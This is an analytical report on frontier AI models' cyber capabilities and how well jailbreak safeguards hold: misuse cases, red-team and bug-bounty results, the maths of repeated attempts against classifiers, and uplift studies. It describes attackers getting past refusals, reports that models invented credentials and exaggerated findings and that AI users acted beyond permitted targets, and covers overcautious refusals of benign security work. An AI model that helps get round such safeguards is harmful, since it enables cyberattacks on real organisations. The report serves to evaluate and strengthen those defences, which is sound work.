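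The security-testing company XBOW came closer to such a comparison. The Decoder reports that in XBOW's tests, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when the models also had the source code. If Opus 4.6 had missed 50 flaws out of 100 without the source code, Mythos Preview would have missed 29. Counting misses requires a set of known flaws, so a bigger search of new software can't explain the difference. The result suggests that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws, at least in the kinds of software that XBOW tests.

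Reports from individual projects differ widely. Experts and AI scanners had already checked curl, a data transfer tool, many times before its maintainers got five reports from Mythos Preview. One was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. By contrast, the maintainer of radare2, a program for analysing compiled software, got 372 reports from Anthropic's scanning service after fixing everything that OpenAI's Daybreak had found earlier in the year. He writes in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) that he spotted no false alarms among the 372.

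These two cases are compatible. Many experts have audited curl, whereas one person maintains radare2's million lines of code as a hobby, so radare2 probably had far more flaws left to find. The cases also show that a single project reveals little about a model. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were too, and that its advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. XBOW's result suggests that this conclusion is slightly too cautious, but nobody has measured the gain over earlier models on real software at a fixed budget.

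### Making the counts comparable

OpenAI's 948, Mozilla's 271 and Anthropic's 23,019 cannot be used to rank the models because they are counts of different things in different software. A fair comparison needs a denominator that testers can count, such as the amount of code searched or the number of attempts. For example, Mythos Preview produced 8 exploits from 18 patches, a rate that can be compared with another model's on the same patches.

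The choice of denominator can change the conclusion. Garrity calculates that maintainers had fixed 0.8% of Glasswing's findings by September, but they had never received most of those findings. They had fixed about 9% of the roughly 2,300 that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn. Counts also depend on the unit. Mozilla grouped 316 Firefox bugs under three CVE numbers, so counting CVEs would give three instead of 316.

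Severity ratings also need to come from the same kind of judge. Among findings where Garrity could compare Claude's ratings with the maintainers', Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers know whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, which a model may not, but they may also have a motive to play down flaws in their own work. Checks by an outside firm, as in Glasswing, help with both problems.

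A useful cost figure would include people as well as computing. OpenAI's $1,280 per flaw covers model usage but not the engineers who built the system or the maintainers who review its patches. An attacker can skip the patches but still needs a system for searching. The more human help the model had, the less the result applies to criminals, most of whom don't have engineers comparable to Mozilla's. Even the radare2 maintainer, whose request took little effort, thought his instructions helped the model reach obscure parts of the program.

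### What attackers have done with commercial models

In most published cases of misuse, attackers used models to carry out familiar attacks faster. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal then threatened to publish the data, sometimes demanding more than $500,000.

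In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. The group relied mainly on existing hacking tools, so the case is better evidence that models can run attacks than that they can find new flaws. OpenAI had similarly reported in October 2025 that attackers among its own users were adding AI to old methods and gaining speed but no new abilities.

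A case from 2026 shows a market forming around jailbreaks. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes research by the security company Cato Networks on a Russian-speaking criminal who calls himself Trim. In March he posted jailbreaks for Claude on a forum, and by June he was marketing a tool that scanned websites for weaknesses. He had bought access to Claude from a reseller for $4. The tool combined Claude Opus 4.8 with the Chinese model GLM-5 and 14 conventional scanning programs, so it is hard to tell how much Claude contributed. The article mentions no victims.

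Safeguards only partly limited these attackers. In the spying campaign, the group got past Claude's training to refuse, and Anthropic later stopped the campaign by detecting it and closing the accounts. Claude's mistakes also slowed the group, since it sometimes invented login details or exaggerated its findings. Trim advised his readers to switch to other models when Claude refused, so the refusals were at least a nuisance. He claimed that one of his jailbreaks worked 90% of the time, but he was promoting his own expertise.

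All the cases above involved models weaker than Mythos Preview. These cases are a poor guide to what a criminal could do with a jailbroken Fable 5, because the attackers did not have a model that could regularly turn a browser flaw into a working exploit.

### Why known cases are a biased sample

A developer can see misuse only on its own service. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any AI company. Even on a monitored service, careless attackers are easier to notice than patient ones who keep their requests looking ordinary. Trim was discovered because he was advertising, which a spy has no reason to do. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they may leave out dull ones because dramatic ones draw more attention to a developer's vigilance or a security company's products.

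The published cases are also misleading about safeguards. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, refusals stop 900 of them, and monitoring later catches 20 of the remaining 100. If the developer publishes those 20 cases, every one will involve an attacker who got past the refusals. A reader might conclude that refusals are useless, even though they stopped 90% of the people who tried. The 80 people who were never caught may be more skilled than the 20 who were, so the published cases could also understate the danger.

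Investigators could avoid some of this bias by starting from break-ins and asking how often the attackers had used AI. This would include attackers who used open-weight models or escaped monitoring. But an exploit rarely shows who or what wrote it, so investigators would often need the attacker's files or the AI developer's logs to find out.

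## How well safeguards hold against expert testers

Published cases of misuse leave out the attempts that safeguards stopped. Safeguard tests provide some of this missing evidence, because testers try to get forbidden help and record their failures as well as their successes. In 2026 the results differed greatly between models. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, could find a universal jailbreak for some leading models for under $300, while Anthropic says that testers found none for Fable 5 in thousands of hours of testing before its launch. The strength of this evidence depends on who did the testing, what access they had and what they counted as a success.

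### How testers run a safeguard test

Testers start with a list of requests that the model should refuse. Many requests are harmful only because of their stated motive, which an attacker can leave out. To address this, FAR.AI made half of its 360 requests so technical and specific that rewording would not make them innocent, and two outside experts rated each of these (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The other half are plainer requests with obvious harmful intent.

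The list covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Its 72 cyber requests deal with malware, network break-ins, stolen logins, data theft, outages and gaining higher privileges. These topics don't include finding flaws in code, so FAR.AI's results are only indirect evidence about that kind of help. Anthropic's test tasks for Fable 5 come closer, since they include exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and taking over a target system.

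The testers' access matters as much as the time they spend. Anthropic and Gray Swan paid outsiders to attack Fable 5's safeguards, but these testers could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that both limits weaken the result. Anthropic's own automated attacker, built on a version of Opus 4.7 that does not refuse requests, had up to 400 turns per task and could go back whenever it was blocked. A real attacker can do the same until someone closes the account.

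Testers also have to decide how often a technique must work. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of its five domains. To save money, its testers first tried each technique on eight requests per domain, then ran only the promising techniques on the full set.

FAR.AI then used a small OpenAI model to check whether the answers were harmful. It scored whether each answer complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contained. The automatic scores agreed with staff's hand labels on 89% of 600 answers. On cyber requests, the scoring flagged none of 92 harmless answers as harmful but missed 5 of 44 harmful ones. At that miss rate, a technique that worked on 80% of cyber requests would score about 71%, below the threshold, so FAR.AI's counts are probably a little low.

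Other testers use more judges. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers 7,826 harmful requests to three Claude models. It counts an attempt as successful only when at least four of five judge models agree. This removes many false successes but probably misses some borderline ones.

A harmful answer can still be wrong, and FAR.AI did not check accuracy, whereas an exploit in one of Anthropic's tasks either works or doesn't. In principle, a jailbreak could also make the model less capable. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% of its score on average, though they tested it on biology questions, not cyber tasks.

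### Which model gave the answer

Testers must also establish which model they have jailbroken, as a dispute over Fable 5 shows. On June 10, 2026, the day after the model's release, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" it. The post included screenshots of answers on sensitive topics such as cybersecurity and explosives.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. According to the company, Pliny had got past the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses.

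A screenshot of a Fable 5 session can show an answer from Opus 4.8, because flagged requests are passed to that older model. Anthropic's traffic records would show which model answered, but outsiders can't see them and have to rely on what the company says. Anthropic avoided this problem in some of its own tests by running Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests instead of passing them on.

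Even if every answer had come from Fable 5, the screenshots would not have shown how often the technique worked or on how many kinds of task. Pliny may have had more evidence, but the post itself was much weaker evidence than a test with a fixed list of requests and a record of failures.

### UK AISI and GPT-5.5

Xander Davies, a tester at UK AISI, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute had broken every system it tested. The time this took varied widely, and for some models it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. UKTN (2025) gives a similar increase, roughly 40-fold, citing the institute's December 2025 report. When every system eventually breaks, the time it takes is more informative than whether it breaks.

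Davies also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. Safeguards therefore don't improve by themselves as models get smarter, and developers have to work on them.

UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to jailbreak GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI's system card describes a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks in which the model used tools over many turns. OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards, which the system card does not list. UK AISI could not confirm that the updates worked, because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem.

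OpenAI also says that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside testers. That doesn't establish that it blocked UK AISI's jailbreak, let alone that the institute would have needed more than six hours to find another. Few attackers have testers as good as UK AISI's, but a state or well-funded criminal group that does could easily spend six hours looking for a jailbreak.

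### Fable 5 before its launch

Anthropic's claim that thousands of hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, which Quartz (2026) also reported, sounds far stronger. The system card details the main outside efforts.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours, then parts of longer attacks |
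| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days on one jailbreak, about five more seeking a universal one | A working Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No ransomware |

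Most of the hours with published details were therefore spent testing a close copy rather than Fable 5 itself. Anthropic believes the two sets of safeguards behave alike, but they are not identical, because the probe that screens traffic has to be trained separately for each model. The system card's figures also account for little more than 1,000 hours of testing, and outsiders cannot judge the rest.

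Hours of testing are also not directly comparable between tests. The public bounty's figures work out to an average of 36 seconds per attempt, which is too short for much careful work on a long attack. UK AISI learned more in its first few hours than bounty participants did in 1,000 hours, because UK AISI's jailbreak drew out answers about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while the bounty's two successes each covered a single task.

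Whether UK AISI's jailbreak counts as universal depends on the definition. It falls short of the "most or all cyber tasks" in Anthropic's system card, because UK AISI could not reliably get Fable 5 to finish a long task. FAR.AI scores only answers in a chat, so the jailbreak would be universal by its definition if it worked on more than 75% of single questions. UK AISI gave no success rate, so it is unclear whether the jailbreak met that threshold.

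Fable 5's safeguards may well have been stronger than GPT-5.5's, which failed completely in six hours, but UK AISI warned against drawing that conclusion from its testing times. It had little time with Fable 5 and spent some of it adapting its methods to long tasks.

Anthropic's goal was for the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. By that standard, they did well on long attacks and poorly on single questions. Long attacks worry Anthropic more, but a single good answer about how to exploit a flaw could still help someone who can do the remaining work.

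UK AISI was still improving its technique when Fable 5 came out, and such work has succeeded before. Anthropic has reported that CAISI and UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in its earlier safeguards, in one case by refining a less effective jailbreak. So UK AISI's partial success is a better guide to the risk than the bounty's many failed attempts. As of June 30, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It did not report how many hours CAISI spent testing the safeguards or CAISI's success rate.

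Anthropic's automated attacker provides the clearest evidence of progress because it attacked several models in the same way. It completed 73% of short cyber tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Some of these tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic says it had seen no successful jailbreak on more realistic tasks.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

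FAR.AI's July 2026 results are easier to compare because it tested every model with the same prompts. It randomly combined 67 known building blocks into 1,000 attack prompts, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations by hand.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random prompts | Universal jailbreaks among 500 hand-picked prompts | Estimated cost of finding one for cyber requests |
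|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The average cost fell to about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the attacker would accept a jailbreak in any of the five domains. These figures cover model usage by someone who already has FAR.AI's tools. A beginner would pay more, but the gap between the companies is too large for that to affect the comparison much. More than three quarters of the hand-picked prompts worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and none did on Fable 5.

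FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for two older models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Both results show how much such a finding depends on the test method. UK AISI had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, although OpenAI's later updates may explain why FAR.AI could not. Anthropic's automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of the short tasks in its test, and updates are less likely to explain FAR.AI's result for that model.

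The more likely reason is that FAR.AI wrote its prompts in advance and did not adapt them to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, and they ran no tests in which the model used tools. They present their test as a minimum standard and say that passing it does not make a model secure. Failing it is more informative, because it means that cheap, widely known techniques are enough to get past the safeguards.

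### What "none found" means

Some simple mathematics shows how much a run of failures can rule out. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 100 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be about 3%. After 1,000 it could be 0.3%.

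FAR.AI's random prompts fit these assumptions fairly well. None of the 1,000 was a universal jailbreak, so the share of such prompts that would work on Fable 5 is probably below 0.3%. But FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The result is therefore compatible with anything from no working combinations to hundreds of thousands.

Timm and colleagues use the same rule to get their figure of $14,200, which is a lower bound on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by drawing prompts at random from FAR.AI's pool. They write that, with 95% confidence, an attacker would have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak if one exists. This is too strong, because a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try. The figure is also the same for every model and domain where FAR.AI found nothing, so it does not show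 that the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally strong.

The rule works much less well for the bug bounty, because the number of independent attempts is unknown and could be far smaller than the total of 100,000. One person may have made thousands of attempts with small variations on the same idea, and many people would have started from the same public techniques. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.003% for 100,000 attempts, but that could be far too low.

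Attackers also learn, so their chance of success changes over time. UK AISI went from single answers to parts of long attacks in about two days by building on what had already worked. Evaluators therefore cannot use failed attempts by people who stop after a minute, however many there are, to infer an upper limit on what such a team will achieve in a week.

### Repeated attempts at a retrained classifier

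Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its retrained classifier against Amazon's technique sounds close to complete protection. If the miss rate is 1% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − 0.99^k

This comes to about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. A program could make 300 attempts quickly.

Misses may not be independent in practice. The classifier might always block some wordings and always miss others. Repeating a blocked wording would then never work, but an attacker who found one that gets through could keep using it. Anthropic has not published how its testers varied the attempts behind the 99% figure. It says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, the 63% is the chance of getting any answer, and the chance of getting a useful one is lower.

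Monitoring and bans limit how often an attacker can try. If the classifier catches 99% of attempts and the developer closes an account after five, each account has about a 5% chance of producing a success, so the attacker would need about 20 accounts on average. If the attack has ten steps and the classifier catches 99% of the attempts at each, the attacker would need about 1,000 attempts, nearly all of which would be recorded as blocked.

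According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, accounts that pass a certain level of cyber risk go to automated review and sometimes to a person, who can restrict or ban them. Anthropic says it doesn't expect to prevent every universal jailbreak, but aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can notice them before anyone uses them at scale.

In SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public*, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks similarly called the protections "speed bumps rather than barricades". He doubted that they would stop attackers with enough time and money.

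Bans are only as effective as the checks that stop banned users from getting new accounts. The criminal Trim paid a reseller $4 for access to Claude, and at that price 20 accounts would cost $80. A ban also does nothing about an attacker who already has what they wanted, so bans work better against attacks that need the model's help for days than against those that need one good answer.

### The cost in harmless requests

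Stricter classifiers also block more harmless work. When Fable 5 was released, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that the model rejected anything loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards, as SC Media also reported. Both tasks fall into categories that Anthropic later listed as benign.

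The safeguards affected under 5% of sessions at launch, and most of those sessions were probably harmless, because attackers are rare. If one session in 1,000 were malicious (an invented figure), a million sessions would include 1,000 malicious ones, and a 5% rate would affect 50,000. Even if the safeguards caught every attacker, 98% of the affected sessions would be harmless.

The harm to each user is smaller than with a flat refusal, since Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. The switch may make little difference for routine debugging, but it matters more on long and complex tasks, where Fable 5's lead over Anthropic's other models is largest.

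Anthropic did not publish how much harder the retrained classifier made the model to jailbreak. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the change was worth making. The benefit was modest if, as Anthropic maintains, weaker models could already do what the jailbroken model did.

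## Whether a jailbroken model gives attackers anything new

A jailbreak adds to the danger only if it lets an attacker do something that other tools would not. Measuring this takes a comparison. For a given attacker and task, uplift is

uplift = P(success with the jailbroken model) − P(success with the best alternative)

where P means probability. The best alternative, or baseline, could be a rival model that needs no jailbreak, an ordinary scanning program or the attacker's own skill. The table works through two cases with invented numbers.

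| Task (invented numbers) | Jailbroken model | Best alternative | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit an easy flaw | 95% | 94% | 1 percentage point |
| Exploit a hard flaw | 30% | 5% | 25 percentage points |

The jailbroken model is far more reliable on easy flaws than on hard ones, but it adds almost nothing to what an attacker could already do with the easy ones. An attacker who used it on 100 easy flaws would exploit about one more than with the alternative, compared with about 25 more for 100 hard flaws.

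Some reports give the advantage as a ratio instead, which can rise even when the difference in percentage points falls. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares teams using AI agents with human-only teams in a CTF competition that the company, which sells security training, held in November 2025. The AI teams solved 42.6% of the "very easy" challenges and the human-only teams 19.1%, a difference of 23.5 points and a ratio of 2.2. On the "easy" challenges, one level harder, the figures were 20.1% and 5.9%, a difference of 14.2 points and a ratio of 3.4. The difference in points is the better guide to harm because it shows how many more attacks would succeed.

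### What an easy test can't show

If every model succeeds at a test, the scores can't separate the models, which is called a ceiling effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 95% and 94% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 8,000 runs with each model. About 30 runs each would be enough to tell 30% from 5%.

Even 8,000 runs of the test on easy flaws wouldn't show how much a jailbroken model helps attackers with hard ones. Suppose one official believes that a jailbroken Fable 5 gives attackers 25 points of uplift on hard flaws, and another believes it gives none. Both expect the model to succeed on an easy flaw about 95% of the time. A success is equally likely under either belief (0.95/0.95 = 1), so it gives neither official a reason to change their mind.

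In the Fable 5 dispute, Amazon's test could not show that the jailbreak gave attackers an advantage on hard flaws, and Anthropic's replication with weaker models could not rule one out.

The commentary *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* calls it plausible that Fable 5 is much less risky than many open-weight models, but the replication can't support that either. The commentary's better argument is that a bypass that gets one answer is hard to sustain through a long attack.

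Only difficult tests can provide evidence about hard flaws. On ExploitBench in May 2026, Mythos Preview took control of V8 far more often than GPT-5.5, so jailbreaking Mythos Preview could have given attackers a real advantage over using GPT-5.5 at that time. How much of that advantage an attacker could get depends on how often the jailbreak works. If q is the chance that the jailbreak keeps working for the whole task, and s is the chance that the unblocked model completes the task, the attacker's chance of success is q × s.

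In the invented figures for the hard flaw, the model succeeds 30% of the time when the jailbreak holds (s), and the alternative succeeds 5% of the time. If the jailbreak holds half the time, the attacker succeeds 15% of the time, so the uplift is 10 points rather than the 25 it would be if the jailbreak always held. If it holds less than one time in six, an attacker with time for only one of the two tools should choose the alternative. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published how often Amazon's technique holds on hard tasks (q), though this would have been their most informative measure of the danger.

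### Skill, money and the stage of the attack

The same model can help one attacker much more than another. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* argues that Mythos is much more dangerous than GLM-5.2 in an amateur's hands, but that a hostile state with hundreds of experts would gain much less from it. This makes sense for a single task that those experts could do anyway, but states also run short of experts. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that AI's main effect is to ease that shortage, which has kept sophisticated attacks from happening at scale. A state could therefore gain almost nothing on any one target and still attack many more targets at once.

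According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' safety frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups. The Forum also doesn't settle how to compare a little help for many people with a lot of help for one. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 novices each attempted one attack and a model raised their success rate by 2 percentage points. About 200 more attacks would succeed, and together they could do more or less harm than a single state breaking into a power grid.

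Amazon's own framework bases its threshold on a "moderately skilled" attacker, roughly someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. To meet it, a model must materially help that person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools and research offer. Going by the published descriptions, the June report contained no new vulnerabilities in real code, so it fell far short of that threshold.

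Cost can shrink an apparent advantage. Suppose that a run with the jailbroken model costs $200 and a run with the alternative costs $50, about what Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 cost on ExploitBench. For the price of one run with the jailbroken model, the attacker can run the alternative four times. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success on the hard flaw is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

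At an equal budget, the uplift is therefore about 11 points instead of 25. An attacker who gets only one try before the defender notices would still gain the full 25.

Speed can matter even when the success rate hardly changes. In Hack The Box's data, AI teams' advantage over human-only teams in challenges solved shrank from 3.2 times across all teams to 1.69 times among the top 5%, while their advantage in speed grew from 1.4 times to about 4 times. AI seemed to help experts mainly by saving them time. The comparison is rough, because nobody assigned the teams at random and the top 5% of AI teams included only six. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, four more than the best AI team.

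Finally, a model's help raises an attacker's chance of success most at the stage where attacks usually fail. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of finding a suitable target, a 10% chance of building a working exploit and a 50% chance of avoiding detection (these numbers are also invented). The whole attack then succeeds 4.5% of the time. A model that guarantees a suitable target increases this only to 5%, whereas one that raises the chance of a working exploit to 35% increases it to almost 16%. That 25-point gain at the exploit stage adds only about 11 points to the whole attack's chance of success, because the attacker can still fail at the other stages.

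### Experiments with people

The most direct way to measure how much a model helps attackers is to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. Few researchers have done this for cyberattacks. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an early attempt with 62 volunteers from Meta, half of them security experts. They spent an hour on hacking challenges with only a search engine, then an hour on different challenges with both a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 model. Because everyone had the model in the second hour, an improvement could have come from practice or from easier challenges.

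Random assignment avoids this problem. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) had 24 novices and 24 experts work out what two compiled programs did, with AI help on one, chosen at random. The help roughly doubled the novices' rate of comprehension, to about the experts' level. The experts gained little, and the model's invented findings sometimes misled them when they looked for vulnerabilities. Understanding a program is an early step in many attacks, but the experiment did not test whether the novices could then carry out an attack.

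The largest trial covered more of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned it from the research organisation RAND, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people below expert level attempted three chains of attack steps. Half had AI models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

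On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 percentage points for people with a technical background. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. But the speed differences were not statistically significant, and neither were most of the completion differences.

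That is weak evidence that the models were harmless. If the trial had about 40 novices in each group, and 30% finished without AI and 48% with it (assumed numbers), the margin of error on the 18-point difference would be about plus or minus 21 points. A trial of this size could easily miss a useful amount of help. Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains could not show a difference (a floor effect).

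In April 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that needed no real knowledge of security. People using chatbots had been given eight hours. Part of the improvement probably came from using an agent that runs commands itself, instead of a chatbot whose advice a person has to carry out. One model also used progress that an earlier one had left on the target, so some of the solutions may have been easier than they looked. Even so, after about eight months of model development, the challenges had gone from being too hard to reveal uplift to being too easy.

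*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects with a newer model and a more open-ended task. The researchers put 40 people into 20 pairs with similar experience and gave one randomly chosen member of each pair Claude Code running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network and report its weaknesses. The researchers also ran the model once without a person.

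| Result | People with AI | People without AI | AI alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The uplift in reaching the internal network was 50 percentage points, though the groups were so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 70. All 40 people got into the outward-facing part of the network, so the measured uplift would have been zero if the exercise had stopped there.

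Here the model found many weaknesses but never got inside alone, so people contributed something it lacked. In a university CTF, by contrast, people seem to have held the models back. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 players who used an AI assistant and found that poor prompts and missing context were often the main obstacle. The best AI agent the researchers ran without people would have come second overall, at a cost of about $96 in model usage. The difference may be that CTF puzzles have a clear goal, while in an open network someone has to decide what is worth pursuing. The study had no group of players without AI, so it can't show how much the assistant helped.

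None of these experiments compared a jailbroken model with the best model already available, as the definition of uplift requires. RAND's control group had no AI, a weaker baseline than any real attacker has, which exaggerates uplift. But half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. A jailbreak might have helped this group, which was about one in five AI users.

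The experiment by Yu and colleagues shows how much the baseline matters. They chose DeepSeek's model partly because it seldom interrupts authorised security work, so their AI users resemble attackers who need no jailbreak. On that network, 65% of the AI users got inside. A jailbroken model that always succeeded could therefore add at most 35 percentage points, but it would appear to add 85 if compared with people who had no AI.

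### A baseline that keeps rising

An attacker who can get the same help from an open-weight model has no need to jailbreak a closed one. Users run open-weight models on their own computers, so they can remove the training to refuse, and the developer can't monitor their use, close their accounts or recall the model.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) rated the open-weight Chinese model about equal to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, based on a combined score from several benchmarks. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's results on two of the benchmarks, with the closed models' outer safeguards off, show that the gap between GLM-5.2 and stronger models varied by task.

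| Model | ExploitBench score | Difficult CTF challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 was 9 points behind Opus 4.8 on the CTF challenges but 36 points behind Mythos Preview on exploits. An attacker who already had GLM-5.2 would therefore have gained little from jailbreaking Opus 4.8 to solve many of the CTF challenges, but could have gained a lot from using an unrestricted Mythos Preview to exploit a browser flaw.

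GLM-5.2's safeguards would have done little to stop attackers. The model refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions, even with a public jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten exploit-development tasks with no malicious framing, it never refused.

UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on separate cyber tasks and just under seven on simulated networks, compared with six to ten months during 2025. Barry gives a similar figure for the later GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch AI's index. A full run on a simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a little over half the cost with Opus 4.6.

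These delays cover only abilities that open-weight models have already matched, so the next ability may not arrive on the same schedule. UK AISI warned that its estimate could not predict when open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, had not matched it. It never took full control of V8, and on "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with the 28.5 that UK AISI and CAISI report for the leading US models. It did finish the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

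Moonshot's next version closed much of the gap. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the new model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Moonshot released the model's weights in November, five months after Fable 5 came out. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so jailbreaking Fable 5 would now give an attacker little extra help with attacks like these, whatever it would have given in June. The result is for whole-network attacks and does not establish that the two models are equally good at exploiting a browser.

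Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) that two of OpenAI's closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into UK AISI's hardest simulated network. UK AISI says that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed its hardest range. A working jailbreak of one of the Astra models could therefore give an attacker a capability that no open-weight model is known to offer. The uplift from jailbreaking a particular model is highest around its release and falls as open-weight models catch up, so an estimate of uplift should state the date it applies to.

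### Whether faster discovery helps defenders more

The risk depends on how much a model helps defenders as well as attackers. Defenders use the same models, but they need time to patch the flaws they find. The table follows one flaw through three situations, using invented numbers of days.

| Day on which... (invented numbers) | Nobody has AI | Both sides get AI on day 0 | Defenders get AI on day 0, attackers on day 180 |
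|---|---|---|---|
| The defender finds the flaw | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Users have installed the patch | 140 | 50 | 50 |
| The attacker has a working exploit | 150 | 15 | 195 |

Without AI, the patch arrives 10 days before the exploit. If both sides get AI at the same time, each finds the flaw much sooner, but patching still takes 40 days, which leaves the attacker 35 days to attack. The defender ends up worse off even though AI speeds up discovery equally for both sides. With a 180-day head start, the defender finishes patching long before the attacker begins.

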